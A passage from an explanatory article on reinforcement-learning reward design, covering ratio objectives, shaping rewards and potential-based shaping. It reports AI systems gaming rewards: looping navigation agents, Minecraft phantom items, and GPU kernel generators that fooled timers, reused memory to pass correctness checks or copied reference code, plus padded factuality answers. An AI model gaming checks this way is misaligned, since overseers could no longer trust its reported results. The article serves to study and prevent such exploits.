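4. Repeat until the price stops changing.

For the robot, we start the method from the reckless policy's ratio of 5 and exclude the parked policy because its denominator is zero.

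| Price | Timid earns | Brisk earns | Reckless earns | Best policy | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 20 | 0 | Brisk | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | −60 | Timid | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | −40 | −180 | Timid | 20 |

When the penalty per unit of the denominator is 5, the method picks brisk, the policy the designer wants. It then raises the penalty to brisk's ratio, which reduces brisk's score to zero, so the method switches to timid. The penalty settles at 20.

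Ma and colleagues prove that the ratio improves at every round until it reaches the best value. If the first guess is too high, one round brings it down to the best ratio or below, and it climbs from there. *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* (Schaible, 1976) showed that the method converges superlinearly, meaning each round removes a growing share of the remaining error.

The final penalty per collision is 20 because the timid policy has a ratio of 20, not because of the harm a collision causes. Suppose the robot discovers an even more cautious policy that makes one delivery per shift with 0.02 collisions. Its ratio is 50, so the penalty rises to 50, although collisions are no more harmful than before. At that penalty, the brisk policy scores 40 − 200 = −160. A better learning algorithm is more likely to find such a policy.

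Ma and colleagues describe the best ratio as "an endogenous product rather than an exogenous input", meaning that it is worked out from the problem instead of being chosen in advance. This is an advantage in finance because, as they note, an investor who subtracts a penalty for risk has to choose its size, which can be subjective, whereas return per unit of risk is more straightforward. The warehouse designer's choice of a collision penalty would be subjective too, but it would at least reflect how bad the designer thinks collisions are. Any penalty below about 9.7 makes brisk better than timid.

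A penalty of 20 deliveries per collision would be right in some situations. Suppose an insurer allows the warehouse 100 collisions a year, and the warehouse can run as many shifts as it likes at no cost. Brisk robots would use up the allowance in 25 shifts and deliver 1,000 parcels. Timid robots would take 1,000 shifts and deliver 2,000. Each collision would then use up allowance that could have brought in 20 deliveries. A ratio makes sense when the denominator is a scarce resource that the agent can put to equally good use elsewhere. Time is often like this, since a machine that finishes one job early can start another. Without the insurer's allowance, though, the collisions a timid robot avoids don't let the warehouse deliver any more parcels.

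### Algorithms for ratio objectives

Suttle, Koppel and Liu say there is little reinforcement learning research on ratios, and explain why ordinary methods don't carry over. Most algorithms estimate the value of a state, the total reward the agent can expect from there on. A ratio has no clear equivalent because its numerator and denominator come from two different reward functions, one for goals and one for collisions.

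*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a general way around this for ratios calculated separately in each episode. The reward at each step is the change in the ratio at that step. These changes add up to the final ratio, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. The agent's state must also include information about the episode so far, because the size of each change depends on it. For a robot with 20 goals and 1 collision, another goal raises the ratio by 1 and another collision lowers it by 10. For a robot with 20 goals and 10 collisions, another goal raises it by 0.1 and another collision lowers it by about 0.18. The conversion is exact, so it preserves the reward for stopping early and the bias towards erratic policies.

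Nägele and colleagues tested their method on the Sharpe ratio, with an agent that traded 11 stock-market sector indices. Earlier work had trained such agents on a step-by-step approximation called the differential Sharpe ratio. The experiment covered ten overlapping periods between 2006 and 2021. In each period, the researchers trained agents on five years of data, picked the one that did best on the following year, and tested it on the year after that.

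| Average Sharpe ratio | Trained on the approximation | Trained on the exact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 10.51 | 13.33 |
| Selection year | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Test year | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Training on the exact ratio raised it substantially in the training years but made no significant difference afterwards. The researchers attribute this to overfitting (the agents learned quirks of the past data) and expect the exact ratio to do better if someone solves that problem. The result is still a warning against relying only on training figures, which showed a clear improvement. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) also optimises the exact Sharpe ratio, but leaves the reward at each step unchanged and changes how the algorithm combines the rewards.

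Most algorithms for the ratio of averages use some form of Dinkelbach's method. *Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Aware Markov Decision Processes* (Suttle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives two algorithms that maximise long-run average reward divided by long-run average cost. Both learn from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. One is a version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The paper proves that this version converges to the best possible ratio when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. The other algorithm adjusts the policy directly while a separate component estimates how well the policy performs.

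The price is present even in algorithms that never mention it. The 2022 paper by Suttle, Koppel and Liu improves a policy by following the gradient, the direction of small changes that raises the objective fastest. They obtain it from the quotient rule of calculus, which for goals and collisions can be rearranged as follows:

gradient of G / C = (1 / C) × (gradient of G − (G / C) × gradient of C)

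The second bracket is the gradient of a linear penalty whose coefficient is the current ratio. When a brisk robot is trained this way, the coefficient starts at 10 and rises as the robot becomes more cautious. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a policy that no small change can improve is the best policy overall. If the designer has chosen the wrong ratio, this removes one accidental protection, since the algorithm won't get stuck at the brisk policy.

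Xu and colleagues' system handles a stream of tasks, each with several stages, and chooses the action with the highest estimated reward minus the price times the estimated cost. After each task, it raises the price if the task's estimated reward exceeds the price times its estimated cost, and lowers it otherwise. They prove that the gap between the system's ratio and the best ratio shrinks at least as fast as the number of steps to the power −1/4, so halving the guaranteed gap takes about 16 times as many steps.

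One of their applications is an online shop that offers discounts, with revenue as the reward and the discount as the cost. They argue that maximising the ratio of revenue to discount makes promotional spending efficient. But suppose a $1 voucher brings in $30 from a customer and a $10 voucher brings in $200. The small voucher has the better ratio, 30 against 20, but the large one leaves the shop with $190 after the discount instead of $29. The shop has the same problem as the warehouse unless its discount budget is fixed and it has plenty of other customers to spend it on.

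Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, apply the idea to a language model that writes programs to train other machine learning models. Some of these programs run much longer than others, so Tian and Yang maximise reward per unit of time. Their algorithm estimates the best achievable rate from past attempts, multiplies it by each program's running time and subtracts the result from the program's score. They show that this approximates Dinkelbach's method in a simplified setting. On 22 tasks based on data-science competitions, the algorithm beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 19.2% within the same time budget. This average excludes the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements.

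They also had to close a loophole for programs that crash. A crash scores 0, so its reward per second is 0, the lowest an ordinary failure can get. But once the algorithm replaces the ratio with a linear penalty, a program earns its score minus the penalty rate times its running time. A program that crashes on its first line takes almost no time, so it earns almost 0. At the correct penalty rate, the best program that attempts the task also earns 0 on average, and all the others that attempt it earn less. If the estimated rate is slightly too high, even the best of them earns less than an instant crash. The delivery robot can exploit the same loophole. At a penalty rate of 21, the timid policy earns 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, while the parked policy earns 0.

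Tian and Yang therefore count every failed program as having used the full time limit and give it a penalty of 10. This works because the computer can easily detect a crash. A program that runs but does very little is harder to exclude, and it can still have a high ratio of score to time. Suppose the score is accuracy. A program that always guesses the most common answer might score 0.5 in a tenth of a second, or 5 per second, while one that trains a proper model might score 0.9 in five seconds, or 0.18 per second. In the example Tian and Yang give, however, the faster program also made better predictions. The task was to identify authors from their writing, and their agent's program ran in 5 seconds, compared with 13 for the ordinary agent's.

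## How do agents exploit rewards that switch on and off during a task?

A threshold or ratio on a shift's totals usually produces a single reward at the end of the shift. Designers also write conditions that the computer checks at every step, so that a reward applies only in some situations. For example, a robot might earn points for turning to face an object, but only when it is close to that object. An agent can exploit this kind of reward by making progress while the reward is on, undoing that progress while it is off, and then earning the same reward again.

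### A reward that applied only near the goal

*OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) describes an exploit of this kind in a simulated navigation task. The agent starts at a random place in an unfamiliar building and receives a photo taken elsewhere in the building. It has to stop within 1 metre of where the photo was taken. At each step it can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

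The researchers began with a reward that Al-Halah and colleagues had proposed in 2022. With the settings in *OVRL-v2*, the reward at step t is:

5 × [stops within 1 m] + 5 × [stops facing the goal] + [d_t < 1] × (θ_{t−1} − θ_t) + (d_{t−1} − d_t) − 0.01

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The distance to the goal, d_t, is measured in metres along the shortest route through the building, and θ_t is the agent's angle to the goal in radians. "Facing" means within 25 degrees.

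The first two terms reward the agent for finishing properly. The third and fourth are shaping rewards for turning towards the goal and getting closer to it, and the last is a small penalty for each step. Al-Halah and colleagues added the angle terms because the usual reward ignored which way the agent was looking when it stopped, and a robot about to pick something up should be looking at it.

The flaw is in the third term. Inside the 1-metre circle, the agent receives a reward for turning towards the goal and an equal penalty for turning away. Outside the circle, there is no penalty for turning away.

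One loop shows the effect. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose we measure the angle from the direction the camera faced when it took the photo, so that only turning changes the angle. The camera faced north, and the agent stands just north of the circle, facing south.

| Part of the loop | Steps | Angle reward | Distance reward | Step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk into the circle | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.01 |
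| Turn to face north | 6 | +3.14 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Walk out of the circle | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| Turn to face south | 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Whole loop | 14 | +3.14 | 0 | −0.14 |

In each loop, the agent enters the circle, turns to look at the goal, leaves and turns back. This returns it to where it started with a gain of 3.00. Four loops earn more than the two stopping bonuses together, and an episode has time for 71. Yadav and colleagues' agent learned to keep repeating the loop and never ended the episode.

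They fixed this by replacing θ with a quantity that equals the agent's actual angle inside the circle and π, the largest possible angle, everywhere outside it. The shaping reward is the decrease in this quantity at each step, wherever the agent is. In the loop above, turning north still earns 3.14, but walking out of the circle now raises the quantity from 0 to π, so the agent loses 3.14. The angle rewards cancel, and the agent loses 0.14 on each loop.

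Yadav and colleagues compared the two rewards on a fairly small neural network that they trained from scratch and on a larger one whose visual system they had already trained on images of buildings. "Path efficiency" here is a standard measure that gives more credit for successes by shorter routes.

| Network | Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Original | 60.6% | 27.9% |
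| Smaller | Corrected | 59.9% | 33.5% |
| Larger | Original | 76.5% | 44.1% |
| Larger | Corrected | 82.0% | 58.7% |

These figures understate the damage because they come from the point in training when each agent's success rate was highest. With the original reward, the agent with the larger network learned the loop after about 300 million of its 500 million training steps. Its training reward then rose sharply while its success rate and path efficiency collapsed, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have thought training was improving.

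Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it shows up only in large enough experiments. The results in the table fit this explanation, since the correction raised the larger network's success rate and slightly lowered the smaller one's, but the networks also differ in ways other than size.

### Earning the same progress twice

The navigation agent's loop depended on crossing a boundary. Other agents have found the same kind of loop in rewards that count progress but ignore setbacks.

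Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so the reward switched on and off with the direction of travel. The agent learned to ride in circles. Suppose each metre of approach earns 1 point and the goal is 1,000 metres away. A circle 40 metres across brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it about 40 metres further away on the other, so each lap earns about 40 points. After 25 laps, the agent has earned as much as it would by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling for more.

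*AI Finds A Way* includes an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II for testing teams of agents. The agents earned reward for reducing an enemy unit's hit points or shield points. But the units of one of the game's races, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time. The agents learned to leave these units alive when they could have killed them, wait for the shields to recover, and then shoot the shields down again to earn more reward.

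Suppose an enemy unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. An agent that kills it at once earns 150 points for damage, while one that lets its shield regrow three times first earns 300. A designer could remove this incentive by subtracting a point for every shield point that regrows, so that the total depends only on how much health and shield the enemy has lost by the end.

The warehouse designer could make this mistake with the delivery robot. Suppose the robot keeps hitting shelves, so the designer adds a reward of 0.5 each time it slows down within a metre of one. The robot can collect this reward repeatedly by slowing down near a shelf, speeding away and coming back. With a linear penalty of 5 per collision, a brisk shift earns 20. A robot that slows down 41 times without hitting anything earns 20.5, even if it never delivers a parcel.

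### Potential-based shaping

The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who showed that some well-known bugs in shaping rewards had a common cause. In their method, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is normally higher in states closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

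γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem is that adding this to any reward function leaves the best policies unchanged.

The loop case is easy to prove if we ignore discounting, so that γ = 1. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and returns to its starting point, so that s_n = s₀. Its total shaping reward is

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_{n−1}))

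Every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀). This is zero because s_n and s₀ are the same state.

This also gives a quick test for a shaping reward. If an agent can return to exactly the same state with more shaping reward than it had before, the reward can't come from a potential function. The original navigation reward fails this test because an agent can earn 3.14 from its angle term on a loop. The corrected reward passes because it comes from a potential equal to minus the sum of the distance and the redefined angle, which is highest when the agent is at the goal and facing the right way.

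With discounting, the same cancellation works over a whole episode. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes the result for an episode of T steps as follows:

shaped return = original return + γᵀ × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term with γᵀ shrinks to zero. The remaining term is constant because it depends only on the starting state, s₀, which the agent's policy can't influence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that every policy's expected return falls by the average potential of the starting states, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

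An agent may still receive shaping rewards on individual steps of a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that loops generate no shaping reward at all. For example, if we consider only the angle part of the navigation potential, with γ = 0.99, an agent that stands outside the circle doing nothing receives −0.99 × 3.14 + 3.14, or about 0.03, at every step. The agent gains nothing by waiting, even though this reward is three times the step cost. If it stands there forever, the discounted sum of these rewards is 3.14, exactly what it would have received for walking in and facing the goal.

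Yadav and colleagues' reward subtracts the new angle from the old one without the factor γ, so with discounting it is close to the theorem's formula but not identical. The agent receives the angle reward a few steps before losing it again, so the gain and the loss no longer quite cancel. At a discount factor of 0.99, our 14-step loop loses about 0.01 instead of 0.14, and at 0.98 it gains about 0.11. This is unlikely to matter here, because each loop also delays stopping bonuses worth 10, but it could matter with a smaller bonus at the end of the task.

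Shaping rewards that aren't potential-based may also be harmless in a particular task. Rewarding each slowdown near a shelf, for example, would do no harm if the robot could visit each shelf only once. But *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that without such knowledge of the environment, the designer can't rule out that the added reward could make a worse policy optimal.

For the real warehouse, the designer can choose a potential of 0.5 when the robot is moving slowly near a shelf and 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the robot then gains 0.5 when it slows down near a shelf and loses 0.5 when it speeds up or drives away. These rewards add up to zero over each visit, so whether the robot learns to slow down depends on whether the collision penalties it avoids outweigh the time it loses, as the designer intended.

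### The end of the episode

For tasks that end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential must also be zero in every terminal state. Otherwise, the term with γᵀ doesn't vanish, and the agent can increase its return by finishing in a state with a high potential.

The corrected navigation reward doesn't meet this condition. An agent that stops inside the circle and faces the goal keeps all the angle reward it earned there. This violation is fairly safe because it only strengthens the incentive to finish close to the goal and facing it.

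In other tasks, it is essential that the potential be zero at the end. Suppose the StarCraft designers had used state augmentation and added the total damage so far to the agents' state. The original reward for damage would then equal the change in that total at each step, which looks like a potential-based reward without discounting. It would also pass the loop test, because the total never falls and the agents never return to the same state. A designer can make any reward look potential-based this way by adding its running total to the state. Setting the potential to zero at the end prevents this, because the last step then takes back everything the agents earned from the damage total, including the extra points for regrown shields.

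Designers have tried to make the method more flexible. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 proposal by Harutyunyan and colleagues for converting any shaping reward into a potential-based one. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion could still change the best policy. They suggested gradually reducing the shaping reward to zero during training, so that the agent gets help at the start, when it needs it most, and finishes with the original reward.

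Designers add shaping rewards to speed up learning, which the theorem also doesn't guarantee. How much a potential helps depends on how well the designer chooses it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with the usual kind on a humanoid robot and found only marginal benefits in learning speed. However, the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to scale, so the designer could get their size wrong with less effect on the robot.

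### Conditions that describe the goal too loosely

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the base reward (the reward before shaping), so if the base reward favours the wrong policy, the shaped reward does too. For example, with a penalty of 10 per collision, the timid delivery robot earns 1 and the brisk one earns 0. Shaping changes both totals by the same amount, so the timid robot still earns more.

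The flipped Lego block from a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues shows how an on-off condition can make the base reward wrong. Counting the height of the red block's underside only while the arm is not touching the block excludes a block that the arm is holding in the air. But if the two blocks are the same height, the underside of an upside-down red block is exactly as high as it would be on top of the blue one.

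The flipped block meets the condition for as long as it lies there, so the arm didn't need to loop or collect the same reward twice. A potential function would not stop the flipped block from meeting the condition. The designer has to change the condition itself, for instance by also requiring the red block to be upright and directly above the blue one. This excludes the flip, but the new condition may still allow other arrangements the designer didn't think of.

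*AI Finds A Way* describes a similar problem with an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to play the video game Minecraft. The agent learned first from videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining a series of items. The first steps included making a crafting table, which the player needs to make a wooden pickaxe.

Minecraft has a recipe book that lets players click on an item they want to make. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the game has filled in the ingredients, the item appears in the inventory anyway, though the player hasn't spent any materials and can't use it. The game doesn't record the item as crafted, but the reward function checked the inventory and rewarded the agent. The agent learned to collect these phantom items. It then had no working crafting table, which the researchers think was the main reason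 it failed to learn even the steps needed to make a pickaxe.

This case involves both a bug in the game and a loose condition in the reward, and fixing either would have prevented the exploit. The game already distinguishes crafting an item from getting it through the glitch, so the reward could have used the game's crafting record instead of the contents of the inventory.

Another version of the agent was trained with the same reward, but had first learned only from the opening minutes of human games. It didn't fall into the trap. The researchers suggest that it had a stronger habit of making basic tools properly, because that is what people do in those minutes. Real tools then let it reach the later rewards. An agent that can already turn a real crafting table into a pickaxe and mine with it would give up more than it gained by making a phantom one. The later rewards therefore provide some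 protection against cheating on the early ones, but only for an agent that gets far enough to earn them, and an agent that discovers the glitch first may never do so.

Sometimes a designer can fix a condition that is too easy to meet by changing one number. *AI Finds A Way* also includes an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red in work published in 2024. The game gives few clear signs of progress, so Whidden rewarded the agent for seeing something new. The program stored shrunken screen images and compared each screen with them. If no stored image was close enough, the agent earned a reward and the program stored that screen too.

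An agent that walks back and forth between two unchanging rooms earns this reward only once for each room. Whidden's agent left its starting room quickly, as he had hoped, but then got stuck in a part of the first town with moving water, flowers and people walking about. These animations kept combining into screens that the program hadn't stored, and each new screen earned a reward. Ten objects that each switch between two images can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different pictures, so the agent could keep collecting rewards without going anywhere.

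With the original threshold, any noticeable change in the picture counted as reaching a new place. Whidden raised the threshold so that a screen had to differ more from the stored images to count as new. The animations then no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

The repair worked because the animations changed the screen less than travelling did, so a threshold between the two could separate them. In a game with a large animated waterfall, or with two towns that look almost alike, the amounts of change could overlap. A low threshold would then reward the agent for watching the waterfall, while a high one would give it nothing for reaching the second town.

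## Where have ratio rewards been gamed in practice?

The delivery robot's exploits are invented, but real systems have gamed ratio rewards in similar ways. The best-documented cases involve language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers have scored these models on how many times faster the code they write runs than an older version, and on what share of their claims are true. A popular training algorithm also divides by the length of each answer, which can encourage long wrong answers even when the reward itself is sound.

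### Faster code for graphics chips

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do much of the heavy calculation in modern AI. The small programs that run on them are called kernels, and few people can write fast ones, so researchers have tried to automate the work. The usual score is

speed-up = running time of a reference program / running time of the new program

A kernel that takes 5 milliseconds when the reference program takes 10 has a speed-up of 2. The kernel must also produce the right output, so the speed-up is a ratio reward with a condition. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks, supplies the reference programs and the tests.

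In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs). The system prompted existing language models, without training them, to write new versions of a kernel. It timed these versions, showed the models some of the correct ones in order of speed, and prompted them again. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as the reference on 186 of the 250 tasks. It reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186 tasks, and a few operations that ran at least 50 times faster.

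Some of the speed-ups were false. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported within days that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they cheated the evaluation. Sakana apologised in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. It said its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases, and that the system could also find other exploits in the tasks themselves.

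*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists a common exploit of this general kind. A kernel that does nothing passes because the evaluation reads its output from reused memory. Like the parked robot, the kernel does no work. It takes almost no time to run, so its speed-up is enormous, and only the correctness check can prevent it from earning the reward.

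In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13×, which fell to 1.49× when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the kernels that exploited the benchmark had false speed-ups of 50× to 120×.

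A few false results can distort the headline figure this much because it is an average of ratios. Among 200 tasks, a single false 120-fold speed-up raises the average by about 0.6. The average can mislead even when every result is correct. If 100 kernels take equally long and one becomes 100 times faster, the average speed-up is 1.99, but the total running time falls by only about 1%.

A large speed-up can be legitimate. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference program performs the full multiplication, including the zeros. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel that skips the zeros and runs 64 times faster. The improvement is real, but the ratio is so large mostly because the reference does unnecessary work.

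CUDA-L1 is closer to the delivery robot than Sakana's system is, because Li and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning with the speed-up as its reward. In an early version, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) exploited the timer. A GPU can run several queues of instructions, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. The model learned to put work in other streams, so the timer stopped before that work finished. This produced an 18-fold overall speed-up that Li and colleagues call entirely artificial.

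They describe three other exploits as well.

| Exploit | How it raised the speed-up | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Extra streams | Work went on after the timer stopped | Wait for all streams before stopping the timer |
| Delayed calculation | The kernel returned a placeholder and did the work during the correctness check | Check that the output is ordinary, finished data |
| Smaller task | The code reduced the size of the problem | Forbid this in the instructions to the model |
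| Stored results | The code returned an earlier answer instead of calculating a new one | Forbid this in the instructions to the model |

Extra streams and delayed calculation work like the robot's faulty bump sensor, because what should be counted still happens but the measurement misses it. Shrinking the problem means doing less of the task. Stored answers should have failed the correctness check, but a few passed because the check allowed small errors.

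As with the robot's hidden collisions, using a ratio greatly increases the reward for these timing exploits. Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds and a legitimate kernel takes 8, a speed-up of 1.25. Hiding all but 0.1 milliseconds of the work from the timer raises the speed-up to 100. A reward for the time saved would rise only from 2 milliseconds to 9.9.

Li and colleagues added more general defences. When the reward jumps, a second model inspects the code for cheating, with the three most similar known exploits as examples. They also keep any one result from dominating the training by measuring each reward in standard deviations from the average and capping it at 1.5. A cheating kernel can still earn that maximum.

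Another precaution is to use a second GPU to re-time any kernel with a speed-up above 3, and to accept the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This catches random timing errors. It wouldn't catch a kernel that does work the timer doesn't measure, because that kernel would look just as fast on the second GPU.

The published version of CUDA-L1 has an average speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. The average covers all 250 KernelBench tasks, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found problems with about 40 of them, according to Lange and colleagues. These problems include inefficient reference implementations and outputs so small that rounding errors can obscure them. The median is therefore the safer guide to what the system achieved. Li and colleagues credit GitHub users with discovering the delayed-calculation exploit, so their own checks had missed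 at least one exploit.

*Kevin* (2025), which describes another team's model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, also reports reward hacking, which it calls "prevalent". The model sometimes copied the reference program. A copy is sure to give the right output but is no faster than the original, so copying exploits the reward's correctness condition, not its speed ratio. The researchers responded with strict rule-based checks.

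Lange and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark as robust-kbench, which tests each kernel on several input sizes and starting conditions and times it in more than one way. A kernel that works for only one input fails. On these tasks, their system's best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as the reference. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a later study of thousands of attempts by three leading models, also evaluates code on tasks held back from the agent. An agent that improves its score on the visible tasks but not on the hidden ones has probably learned to exploit the test.

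### The share of claims that are true

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, and an obvious way to discourage this is to reward factual precision:

precision = supported claims / all claims

An answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 has a precision of 0.9, while an answer with a single supported claim has a precision of 1. A model can therefore raise its precision by making fewer claims, just as the timid robot raises its ratio by making fewer trips.

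Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, set out to train a model on factual precision without this side effect. They used an automatic tool called VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. Their reward for an answer with F supported claims out of T is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × [better than the reference answer]

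The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. It equals μ if another language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and zero otherwise. Answers in the wrong format get a reward of −1.

The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, with different weights on these terms. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. "Win rate" is how often a separate, stronger language model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

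| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

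The model trained on precision alone gave answers with more supported claims than the original model's, although Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that optimising only for factuality led to much shorter and less detailed answers. The 1 added to the denominator may be part of the reason. A single correct claim scores only 1/2, while 50 correct claims score 50/51, so very short answers lose much of their advantage.

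An earlier stage of training gives better evidence of the model saying less. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the original model write ten answers to each question, kept the one with the highest precision, and trained the model to imitate those answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for the ratio probably contributed to the drop, though the worked examples in the prompt could also have made the answers shorter.

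The reinforcement learning did produce padding. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Suppose a model can make five claims about a person and only three are right, for a precision of 0.6. If it adds 20 safe facts about the person's profession, its precision rises to 23/25, or 0.92, much as the robot raises its score by shuttling parcels between neighbouring shelves.

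Chen and colleagues see the same problem in the low win rates. The detail term was meant to prevent short answers, but padding also raises F and so earns the detail reward. When they added this term to precision, the win rate fell to 36.9%, and they found more general statements that had little to do with the question. Some of the difference between the two versions may be chance, since going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward at λ = 0.01.

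The relevance term raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. The main model's reward uses only precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. This formula can still reward padding, because the relevance bonus is 0.1, and padding that raises the first term by more than that increases the total reward even if the bonus is lost. The measure of success also depends on language models throughout, and Chen and colleagues had no human check because of the cost. They did use different models for training and evaluation, which makes it less likely that the trained model just learned the quirks of one judge.

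### Dividing by the length of an answer

In the cases so far, the designer chose a ratio as the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models to reason, introduces a ratio even when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program scores them. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The algorithm makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. How strongly it adjusts each token depends on the answer's advantage divided by the answer's length.

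| Answer | Advantage | Length in tokens | Adjustment per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | +1 | 100 | +0.01 |
| Right and long | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong and short | −1 | 100 | −0.01 |
| Wrong and long | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong. The exploit is the reverse of the timid robot's, because when the numerator is negative, increasing the denominator brings the ratio closer to zero. Suppose the warehouse scores the robot on its net reward per hour, with a penalty of 10 per collision. A reckless robot that earns 60 before penalties and has 12 collisions in an eight-hour shift nets −60, or −7.5 an hour. If it can extend the shift by parking for another eight hours, its score improves to −3.75.

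This is a borderline case of specification gaming because a long wrong answer gets the same reward as a short one, so lengthening it doesn't improve the model's return. The bias is in how the algorithm learns from the reward, and a designer who checked only the reward function would not find it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer as it was trained with GRPO, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias from dividing by length may explain some of the increase. They propose Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. They report that it stops wrong answers from growing steadily longer and preserves the model's reasoning performance. But it also makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Chen and colleagues used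 Dr. GRPO to train their factuality model.

Liu and colleagues also found the division in several popular implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, in which every piece of text has the same length. Dividing by length is harmless there because the length is constant, but it causes problems when the model controls the length.

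The evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers only, which supports Liu and colleagues' explanation fairly directly. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers averaged 295 tokens under GRPO against 281 for the baseline, while right answers stayed at 212. But that test used only 100 questions, so the 14-token difference could easily be chance. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model trained with GRPO gave longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right, but this could also be because harder questions need longer answers.

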